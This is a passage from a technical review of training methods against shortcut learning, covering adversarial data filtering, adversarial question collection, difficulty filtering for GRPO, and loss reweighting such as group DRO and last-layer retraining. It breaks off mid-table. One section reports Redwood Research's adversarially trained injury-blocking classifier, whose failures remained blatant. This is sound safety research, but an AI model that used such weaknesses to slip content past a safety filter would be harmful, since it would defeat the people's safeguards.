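Some failures may come from wrong labels, since a model that recognises the object is marked wrong when the label is wrong. Wrong labels can't explain most of the failures on ImageNet-A, because graduate students agreed with about 90% of the labels and Li's volunteers had to remove fewer than 2% of the pictures. They could explain a much larger share of the failures on a set that nobody had checked by hand.

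Shared training data is a stronger candidate. Most of the networks in these comparisons were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, including the same pictures of stingrays in water. Li and colleagues cite a model that scored 83.7% on ImageNet-A after also training on a very large collection of other pictures from the web. That model was also much larger, and the extra pictures might have come from the same sources as ImageNet-A, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

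Some pictures may also be hard for any viewer. On ImageNet-A-Plus, the networks did best on pictures that both human viewers recognised and worst on those that neither did. Examples that are hard for everyone will transfer between models even if the models share no shortcut.

Examples that defeat one model don't always defeat another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an earlier language study in which examples that defeated BERT didn't reliably defeat the weaker GPT-1. Failures that don't carry over may reflect the design or training of one model more than anything in the data.

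Researchers can separate the explanations by varying the data and the design independently. McCoy and colleagues did part of this with HANS. Their models had very different designs but the same training data, and they failed in similar ways. Changing the data repaired most of the models. For ImageNet-A, researchers could train several copies of ResNet-50, each on photographs from a different source. If all the copies failed on the same correctly labelled pictures, shared training photographs would be an unlikely explanation, and the network's design or the difficulty of the pictures would be more plausible.

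## Training on filtered data

In McCoy's experiments, adding training examples aimed at known shortcuts fixed most of the models. Filtering the training data might do the same without anyone having to identify the shortcuts. If most easy examples are ones that shortcuts solve, removing them makes the shortcuts less useful during training. But it also leaves the model less data to learn from, and some of the removed examples were easy even without a shortcut.

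### AFLite on SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues tested this with the milder of their two filtered versions of SNLI, which keeps 182,000 examples. They trained RoBERTa-large on this set, on the full 550,000 examples, and on a random 182,000 of the full set. They tested each model on sentence pairs from other sources. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, in per cent, over five random seeds. The HANS rows cover only the examples on which the named heuristic gives the wrong answer.

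| Test | Full SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 56.6 ± 14.7 | 94.1 ± 3.5 |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 19.6 ± 5.6 | 46.3 ± 6.0 |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7 ± 7.1 | 13.8 ± 2.9 | 38.5 ± 15.2 |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8 ± 1.6 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 53.9 ± 1.6 |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9 ± 2.5 | 68.4 ± 3.0 | 79.1 ± 1.0 |
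| Stress test, noise | 79.8 ± 0.8 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | 79.5 ± 0.4 |

Training on the filtered data gave higher accuracy than training on the full data for all three HANS heuristics. The 18-point gain on subsequences is much larger than the variation between runs. The gain on constituents is nearly as large, but with a standard deviation of 15.2 over five runs, it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model still scored below the 50% expected from guessing on both of these heuristics, so filtering weakened the shortcuts without removing them.

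Some of the gain may come from the model answering "entailment" less often, rather than from better understanding of the sentences. The right answer to every example in these rows is "not entailment", so that change alone would raise the score. This is plausible because the stricter filtered version of SNLI had many more neutral examples than contradictions, and the milder version may have a similar imbalance. Scores on the other half of HANS, where the heuristics give the right answer, would show whether this happened.

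Filtering made little difference outside HANS. It raised accuracy by about a point on diagnostic examples that test logic or word meaning. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 72.0% on a stress test with distracting material, and from 72.6% to 69.9% on diagnostic examples about who did what to whom. This last loss is larger than the standard deviation, although Le Bras and colleagues say that the filtered model matches or exceeds the full one to within that margin. The loss is also hard to reconcile with the HANS results, because HANS's lexical overlap sentences, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor", test much the same skill.

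World knowledge is the exception, because the model trained on the random subset did best. Perhaps training on less SNLI data preserves more of RoBERTa's earlier knowledge. Someone who compared only the filtered and full models would have credited the filter with a two-point gain, but random deletion produced a larger one.

Le Bras and colleagues also trained the full and filtered models further on each round of Adversarial NLI. Starting from filtered rather than full SNLI raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round, from 48.3% to 49.1% in the second and from 50.1% to 52.8% in the third. They report no random-subset results or standard deviations for this test, so the second-round gain in particular could be noise.

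### ImageNet and the choice of baseline

For images, Le Bras and colleagues trained EfficientNet networks on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite had kept and tested them on ImageNet-A.

| Training data | EfficientNet-B5 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 16.5% | 20.6% |
| Random 40% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Filtered 40% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

The researchers describe this as an improvement of up to 2%, which is correct relative to training on a random 40% of ImageNet. Compared with training on all of ImageNet, filtering halved EfficientNet-B7's accuracy. For someone who can train on only 40% of the pictures, the filter seems slightly better than a random choice, though the researchers report no repeated runs. Anyone who has all the pictures and can train on them is better off using them all.

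The size of the SNLI result also depends on the baseline. On HANS's lexical overlap examples, training on the filtered data scored 5.7 points higher than training on the full data and 37.5 points higher than training on the random subset. Most of the larger gain reflects the 32-point drop caused by discarding two thirds of SNLI at random. Quoting only the larger gain would greatly overstate the benefit of filtering to someone who has the full dataset.

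Le Bras and colleagues attribute the difference between text and images partly to pretraining. RoBERTa had learned from a large body of text before it was trained on SNLI, so it mainly needed the sentence pairs to learn the task. EfficientNet had to learn everything about pictures from ImageNet, including how to tell 1,000 classes apart. If this explanation is right, filtering should do less harm to an image model already trained on a much larger collection. An alternative to filtering is to keep the easy examples but give them less weight in training.

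### A randomised test of adversarial questions

People can also write new training examples that a model gets wrong. Comparing such data with ordinary data is difficult because the writers who take on adversarial work may differ from other writers. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues avoided this problem in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) by assigning crowd workers to groups at random.

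All the workers read the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, wrote five questions per passage and highlighted the answers in the text. One group earned a bonus for each question that BERT answered wrongly. A second group earned a bonus for each question that ELECTRA, another pretrained language model, answered wrongly, and a third wrote ordinary questions without a model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

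For the comparison with BERT, the researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions from each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same group had written, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and the third contained ordinary questions. The researchers trained each of several models ten times on each set. The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the correct ones.

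| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on any adversarial questions | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

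Adversarial training data helped on the first two tests, which people had also written to defeat a model. Ordinary questions were better training data for the others. The pattern was stronger when the researchers trained BERT itself. Ordinary questions then gave significantly better results on nine of 12 outside datasets, by more than ten points on six of them.

The first two columns are the most relevant to filtering, because an adversarial filter applied to the second training set would keep the kind of questions in the first. With equal amounts of data, training only on the successful questions lowered accuracy on every test in the table except the first, where accuracy rose by half a point.

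The likely reason is that writers avoided the questions BERT answered well. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. For "who", the counts were 220 and 159. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore has fewer training examples about dates and people, which are common topics in ordinary tests. AFLite could cause a similar gap by removing a whole type of example that its adversary predicts well.

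Mixing in ordinary data helped. When the researchers added 23,100 existing questions to each set, RoBERTa scored 45.7% on BioASQ after training with the unfiltered adversarial questions, compared with 43.1% after training with ordinary ones. On NewsQA, the adversarial questions still gave the lower score, 41.6% compared with 44.2%. It seems safer to add adversarial questions to ordinary data than to replace ordinary data with them.

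### More rounds of writing

Kaushik's workers tried to fool models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that the benefits of adversarial data would appear only after many rounds, as writers ran out of simple ways to fool an improving model. To make many rounds affordable, they used only ten paragraphs from old books as premises for natural language inference. Workers wrote 550 hypotheses per round for 20 rounds, under three conditions: with no model, with a fixed RoBERTa model, and with a RoBERTa model retrained after every round.

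For the test, researchers wrote just under 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, working without a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the highest accuracy. By the end, the data written against the updated model was best, at 84.4%. It led to 26% fewer errors than ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. The adversarial set was slightly smaller, because more of its examples failed the label checks, so its advantage didn't come from size.

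Wallace and colleagues found that the adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied than the ordinary ones. They also contained weaker cues, since a model that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.7% on them and 75.4% on the ordinary ones. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much, but the researchers still judged the method better value over many rounds.

Some of the benefit was specific to RoBERTa, the model the workers had written against. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a newer model, on the same data, it scored 85.8% with the adversarial examples and 83.1% with the ordinary ones, a gap of 2.7 points, which is about half of RoBERTa's.

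This result conflicts with Kaushik's less than it seems to, because Wallace's main test used the same ten paragraphs the models had trained on. On HANS and on MultiNLI's test of unfamiliar kinds of text, training on any of the three kinds of data barely changed accuracy. Even on the main test, the model scored below the human level of 93.2% after training on 700 examples per paragraph. More rounds can improve coverage of a narrow task, but there is little evidence here that they improve a model's accuracy on text from new sources.

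### Redwood Research's injury classifier

For some classifiers even one missed case is too many. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this with a language model that continued short stories and a classifier meant to block any continuation in which a character was injured. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) replaced about 19,000 ordinary examples in the classifier's training set with examples based on failures that people had found, keeping the total at 166,210.

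People then needed about twice as long to find a new failure. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a software aid and from 20 to 44 minutes without one. The second increase is a factor of 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

On ordinary stories, the classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries both before and after the extra training. This is good evidence that the training did no serious harm, but two misses are too few to detect a moderate improvement. The miss rate was low in large part because the classifier blocked any continuation it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This strict threshold also made it reject about a quarter of harmless continuations.

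Ziegler was more cautious four months later. Posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, Ziegler wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim, that adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures, and that blatant failures remained. The team also regretted the positive tone of its first announcement.

The classifier may have learned to recognise telltale signs of the examples people had written to fool it, and to give those examples higher scores, without getting better at detecting injuries elsewhere. A later check found that it did badly even on those examples. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out examples of the latest type harmless, although most of them contained an injury. The doubled search time was measured at the strict cutoff, where a tiny rise in the classifier's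 score is enough to block an example.

The team didn't regard this as proof that the method fails. Most of the examples were borderline cases, and the team had used a small model and updated the classifier only once while collecting the final type. Wallace's experiment gives some reason to think more frequent updates would have helped.

### Problems that a language model always fails

In the experiments so far, every training example came with a correct answer, so a model could learn from an example it had always got wrong. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models on mathematics and programming, a model can't learn from a problem it always gets wrong. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.

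Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. The advantage Aᵢ determines how strongly training makes that answer more likely, or less likely if Aᵢ is negative. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is set to zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

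A strict adversarial filter would therefore be a poor way to choose training problems for GRPO, because it would favour the problems the model always fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the task was so far beyond the model that its reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. No amount of further training on those groups would have raised it.

The useful problems are those with mixed results. If the model solves a problem with probability p, its pass rate, then a group of G independent answers is mixed with probability

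1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With 16 answers, this is about 15% at a pass rate of 1%, 56% at 5%, and nearly 100% at 50%. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) notes that the size of the update scales with √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 at a pass rate of 50% but only 0.10 at 99%. The paper also cites an experiment in which problems with pass rates above 75% produced much smaller gains than those between 25% and 75%.

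### Which difficulty band to keep

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, recommend training on problems of intermediate difficulty. At each training step, their method generates 16 answers per problem, discards problems whose pass rate is outside a range such as 20% to 80%, and draws replacements until the batch is full. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks above that of unfiltered GRPO, by 4.2 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 4.5 points for one with 7 billion. It also overtook the unfiltered method in less than half as many updates. The smaller model's largest gain was ten points on AIME, a difficult school competition. However, AIME scores move in steps of about 3.3 points, so the gain probably represents only three more problems solved.

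The timing of the filter mattered. When the researchers filtered the problems only once, before training, using the smaller model's pass rates, that model averaged 26.3%, the same as with no filter. Pass rates change as a model learns, so a problem in the middle band at the start may soon be too easy.

Bae and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the middle. They measure the distance D between the starting model and the best model that the training objective allows, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the start:

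D = log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

They state that D is always at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), a bound that is largest at a pass rate of 50%. But at p = 0.5 and β = 1, their formula for D gives 0.120, slightly below the bound of 0.125. With smaller values of β, D is largest at lower pass rates, around 10% when β is 0.1. The theory therefore supports keeping problems with mixed results, but not specifically those with pass rates near 50%.

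In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) favour training on harder problems. They sampled five answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of 7,473 school mathematics problems, and trained models with GRPO on different tenths of the set. The table shows the gain in accuracy over the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
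|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |

Pikus and colleagues emphasise the gap between training on the hardest problems and training on the easiest, which is more than 30 points for the two Qwen models. The random tenth is the better baseline, since few people would deliberately train on only the easiest problems, and the hardest tenth beats it by between one and five points. They also report that only the hardest tenth improved results on a later AIME test, from 33.3% to 40.0%, a difference of one question out of 15.

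The comparison with the full dataset is more encouraging. Three models trained only on GSM8K problems that they had initially solved less than a quarter of the time reached 92%, 84% and 86%, compared with 85%, 77% and 85% when trained on all the problems. On a second task, tracking objects as they changed places, one of three models did better with all the data.

The two recommendations are closer than they look. Pikus's hardest problems were hard relative to the rest of GSM8K, but the models could solve many of them some of the time. Between 30% and 40% of the groups from the hardest tenth had mixed results during training, compared with 4% to 8% from the easiest tenth. Even a problem that the model fails on all five attempts may be solvable, since a problem with a true pass rate of 20% will produce five failures about a third of the time. A selection made once, before training, should also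 aim for harder problems than one updated at every step, because the problems get easier as the model improves.

Recent practice seems to follow this compromise. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on problems that were hard but not impossible, and removing the easier ones as the model improved. The report warns that when a model solves nearly every problem, the checking program's mistakes can dominate what the model still learns. An erratic checker is particularly troublesome for a difficulty filter because it gives equally good answers different rewards, which makes the problem appear to have the ideal difficulty.

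Many problems in a hard set can also be of little use for training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes using 919 difficult tasks to train a model to write programs that a computer can prove correct. Many of these tasks contributed little because the model always failed them.

Researchers have found several ways to train on problems that the model always fails. *VeriGate* (2026) gives credit for individual steps of a solution. It trained a small model on 280 GSM8K problems and 2,969 harder mathematics problems for which every sampled answer had earned zero, and this model did better than the same model trained with ordinary GRPO. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites the problems in other forms and gradually raises the difficulty. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% in earlier work.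 Other methods change the update so that wrong answers still affect it, but *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) objects that they treat all wrong answers much alike, however close they were to a solution.

### Controls for a training experiment

Anyone who reports a benefit from training on filtered data should include these comparisons:

1. **A random subset of the same size.** Draw several, and match the filtered set's mix of labels in at least one of them, since the filter may have changed that mix.
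2. **The full dataset.** Give each model the same number of updates in one comparison, and let each train until it stops improving in another. Otherwise a smaller dataset may win or lose because of the training schedule.
3. **Several out-of-distribution tests.** Include examples on which the suspected shortcut gives the right answer as well as the wrong one, and at least one test that nobody built to defeat a model.
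4. **Several random seeds.** Report the spread as well as the average. With five runs and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 19 points in each direction.

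## Changing the loss to weight hard examples

A filter in effect gives every training example a weight of one or zero. The alternative is to keep the whole dataset and make some examples count for more than others. Plain training minimises the average loss over all n examples:

J = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓᵢ

The loss ℓᵢ is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If 95% of the cows stand on grass, a rule that detects grass keeps the average loss low, and the few cows on beaches do little to raise it. Giving those cows a large weight raises the rule's weighted average loss. Finding them is hard because usually nobody has marked which cows are on beaches. The methods below rest on different assumptions about why examples are hard.

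### Focal loss

Focal loss shrinks each example's loss according to how well the model already predicts it:

FL = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

Focal loss comes from object detection, where a network classifies a huge number of regions in each picture, nearly all of them plain background. It is based on the assumption that the main problem is the number of easy examples, whose small losses add up. With γ = 2, the factor (1 − p)² is 0.01 for an example at p = 0.9 and 0.81 for one at p = 0.1. This increases the ratio of the harder example's loss to the easier one's from about 22 to about 1,770.

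Suppose a model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9 on 900 of 1,000 examples and 0.1 on the other 100, of which 30 are mislabelled. Compared with plain training, focal loss cuts the easy examples' share of the total loss from 29% to 0.5%, but raises the mislabelled examples' share from 21% to 30%. Focal loss depends only on the probability given to the recorded label, so a boat labelled "cow" gains as much relative weight as a cow on a beach with the same probability. The extra weight also disappears once the network has memorised the beach cows in its training set, even if it still fails on new ones.

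### Just Train Twice

To test whether a weighting scheme weakens a shortcut, researchers need data that records the cue. Most studies use Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only about 1% of the training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to decide whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and only about 1% of the pictures show blond men. In each dataset, the label and the cue (background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA) together define four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four.

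Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, assume that a network learns the simplest cue first, so that its early mistakes are mostly examples where the cue fails. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network with the plain loss for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set, E.
3. Train a second network on all the data, counting each example in E λ times.

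The second network therefore minimises

J = λ · Σ_{i∈E} ℓᵢ + Σ_{i∉E} ℓᵢ

The second step works like an adversarial filter, but it keeps the examples outside E in the training data. Training of the first network has to stop early, because E contains the examples that network misclassifies and would be almost empty if it fit nearly every label. On Waterbirds, training the first network for 40 to 60 epochs worked well, and worst-group accuracy dropped when that training was much shorter or longer.

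The error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. The published figures imply that just over half of it was waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct label. The network probably misclassified them because only 23% of the training pictures show waterbirds. Giving them extra weight still helped, since leaving them out of the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

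Liu and colleagues also replaced every picture in E with another from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only to 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the balance between groups. The particular pictures that the first network missed add little further benefit.

### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (2020) trains two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased. It assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real task, so a network that concentrates on easy examples will learn mostly the shortcut. The biased network uses a loss called generalised cross-entropy:

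GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

Compared with the plain loss, this multiplies each example's effect on training by p^q. With q = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.93 at p = 0.9 and 0.20 at p = 0.1, so the network reinforces what it already predicts well. The main network then gives each example the weight

W = ℓ_biased / (ℓ_biased + ℓ_main)

where both losses are plain ones. Suppose the biased network gives a beach cow's correct label a probability of 0.05 and the main network gives it 0.50. The weight is 0.81. For a pasture cow with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70, the weight is 0.13.

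A mislabelled picture that both networks predict badly gets a weight of about 0.5, which gives some protection compared with focal loss. But if the main network starts to memorise the wrong label and its probability for that label rises to 0.50, the picture gets the same weight as the beach cow.

### Product of experts

Product of experts also uses a biased model, but one that the researcher trains first and then keeps fixed. In natural language inference, it could be a hypothesis-only classifier. During training, the method adds the two models' log-probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one:

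log p_combined(y) = log p_main(y) + log p_biased(y) − log Z

Here Z is the rescaling term. Training minimises the loss of the combined prediction but updates only the main model, which makes predictions by itself at test time.

Suppose the correct label is "contradiction", and the biased model gives it 0.90 because the hypothesis contains "nobody". The main model has learned nothing yet and gives each of the three labels one third, so the combined probability is 0.90. The gradient determines how strongly training raises the main model's score for the correct label. Its size is one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.10 here, compared with 0.67 in plain training. Because the biased model already gets the example right, training on it does little to teach the main model the cue. If the biased model instead gives the correct label 0.05, the gradient is 0.95.

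This method requires a good guess about the cue. If the biased model is too capable, it also solves examples by legitimate means, and the main model learns little from them. Wrong labels can also have a large effect. For example, one SNLI pair is labelled as entailment although the premise says a woman is laughing and the hypothesis says she is not. A hypothesis-only model would probably favour contradiction, so the method would push the main model hard towards the wrong label.

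### Group distributionally robust optimisation

If every training example has a group label, there is no need to infer groups from errors. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the subject of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

J = max_g (1/n_g) · Σ_{i∈g} ℓᵢ

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The method assumes that the important failures are concentrated in known groups and that a plain average hides them because some groups are small. In practice, each training step uses all the groups, and a group's weight grows when its loss has been high.

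A large network can memorise every training example in a small group. The group's training loss then falls to nearly zero, leaving little for the objective to reduce, although the network may still fail on new examples. Group DRO therefore needs early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights. An optional adjustment adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group. The amount added for a group of 100 examples is ten times the amount for a group of 10,000.

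### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Liu and colleagues compared plain training with four of the alternatives. One was CVaR DRO, which at every step concentrates on the fixed fraction of examples with the highest current loss and needs no group labels for training. The comparison doesn't include focal loss or product of experts. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

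| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 72.6 / 97.3 | 47.2 / 95.6 |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9 / 96.0 | 64.4 / 82.5 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0 / 91.2 | 77.2 / 85.1 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7 / 93.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 |

*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 44.9 ± 5.3% for plain training and 79.7 ± 2.9% for Just Train Twice. This gain is much larger than the variation between runs.

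They can also increase the number of errors overall. On 1,000 typical CelebA pictures, Just Train Twice would make about 76 more errors than plain training. About ten of the pictures would show blond men, and Just Train Twice would get three more of those right. That may be a good trade if failures on a small group are especially harmful, but it is a poor one if all errors matter equally.

CVaR DRO probably did worse because the set of examples it concentrated on kept changing. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of those examples, compared with 19% of Just Train Twice's fixed error set. Updating the error set every ten epochs also lowered worst-group accuracy, to 77.1%, while updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. Frequent updates helped the difficulty filter that Bae's group used in reinforcement learning because pass rates change as a model learns, whereas an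 image's background stays the same.

### Group labels in the validation set

All the scores in the table depend on group labels, even for the methods that don't train on them. Liu and colleagues chose the settings for every method, such as training length and the weight λ, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell sharply.

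| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Plain training may do better than any of these when no group labels are available. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports worst-group accuracies of 74.9% and 46.9% for plain training without group labels. Those figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but nothing here suggests that Just Train Twice helps someone who doesn't know what the groups are.

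The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the usual set, or 119 pictures, gave 86.9%, but a twentieth gave only 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth still gave 82.2%, probably because that was 993 pictures. Labelling a hundred or so backgrounds takes little work, but someone first has to suspect that the background matters. Automatic slice discovery can suggest groups to check.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) treats this dependence as a separate category of supervision. It lists Just Train Twice as supervised by validation groups, between group DRO and methods that use no group labels.

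### Retraining only the last layer

The methods so far assume that a network with a shortcut needs different training throughout. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether such a network had already learned to recognise the birds. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how often the background matched the bird, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on birds on a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

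| Training pictures in which the background matches the bird | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds classified the birds well once the background was removed. It had learned features of both the bird and the scenery, but its last layer, which turns features into a class, gave the scenery too much weight. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, where they may have learned much about birds. In a test without pretraining, the researchers stacked a simple digit above a picture of a car or truck. When the digit always predicted the class, they could not classify the vehicle well from the network's features.

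Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network in the usual way, discards its last layer, and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The tested version drew that set from the validation data, retrained the last layer on ten random balanced selections, and averaged the results. DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, close to group DRO, without group labels for the training set. It relies on the validation labels more than Just Train Twice does, because it trains on them as well as using them to choose settings.

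### Later tests of last-layer retraining

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out data was better balanced than the original training data. Earlier studies had reported that retraining could help even when the held-out data was just as unbalanced. The paper varied the balance of the training and held-out data separately while keeping their sizes fixed. On all four datasets it used, retraining with no balancing at all either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within the normal variation between runs.

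This also explains automatic feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer without group labels. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), adjusted for class size. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.9. Hill and colleagues argue that this works by indirectly balancing the groups, because a plainly trained network does worse on small groups. That agrees with the picture-swapping experiment on Just Train Twice.

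Their results also suggest that discarding data can work better than reweighting it. When they balanced the groups by giving small ones more weight, worst-group accuracy fell sharply as training went on, both on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or harmless. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest avoided this drop. Both methods balance the groups, but heavily weighting a small group gives the network the same few examples to memorise again and again.

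*SAGE* (2026) reports a much lower score for DFR on CelebA, 62.8% with a balanced, human-selected validation set. Its experiments used a single run, without the original method's repeated selections and regularisation. The same simplified setup reached 89.7% on Waterbirds. Averaging over repeated selections is therefore worth keeping when DFR is used on a dataset with a very small group.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tests the methods under harder conditions, with severe shortages of data. Each method received 800 training and 200 validation pictures, which included only eight training and two validation pictures from each small group. The study also used 1,507 microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, whose smallest group had 93 training examples. In the tissue pictures, which show healthy or cancerous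 cells, the cue is a colour tint that differs between two hospitals. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, two small groups | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| CelebA, one small group | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 67.9 |
| Tissue, two small groups | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Tissue, one small group | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 36.2 |
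| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

CFKD (Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation) edits pictures until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. CFKD adds the edited pictures whose true class stayed the same to the training data. Delzer and Bender rank it first, mainly by average accuracy across groups, but group DRO had much higher worst-group accuracy on the tissue pictures. Bender also helped devise CFKD. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods didn't have.

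The tests were somewhat unfavourable to the older methods. DFR had to reuse training pictures, although its inventors recommend fresh ones, and group DRO started from a biased network. Even so, the CelebA results suggest that eight examples are too few for either method to correct a complicated cue such as gender. With only two validation examples in a small group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so using it to choose settings is close to guesswork. In a few cases the methods did better with inaccurate, automatically generated group labels than with the true ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute to this unreliable way of choosing settings.

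Group labels also protect only the groups that someone has defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a small Waterbirds group, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the methods it tested. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied DFR on medical data and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy while the model remained susceptible to spurious cues.

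The Waterbirds dataset has wrong labels, because three of its "waterbird" species are landbirds. A picture of one of these birds on land is therefore put in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. A method that gives this group more weight also gives more weight to its wrong labels, and some of the errors measured in the group are correct answers.

### Reducible holdout loss

None of these methods checks whether an example can be learned. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, point out that examples with a high loss are often noisy or of little relevance to the task. Their method subtracts the loss of a reference model trained on separate, held-out data:

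reducible loss = ℓ_current − ℓ_reference

It then trains on the examples where the difference is largest. These hypothetical losses show how it treats different cases:

| Example | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
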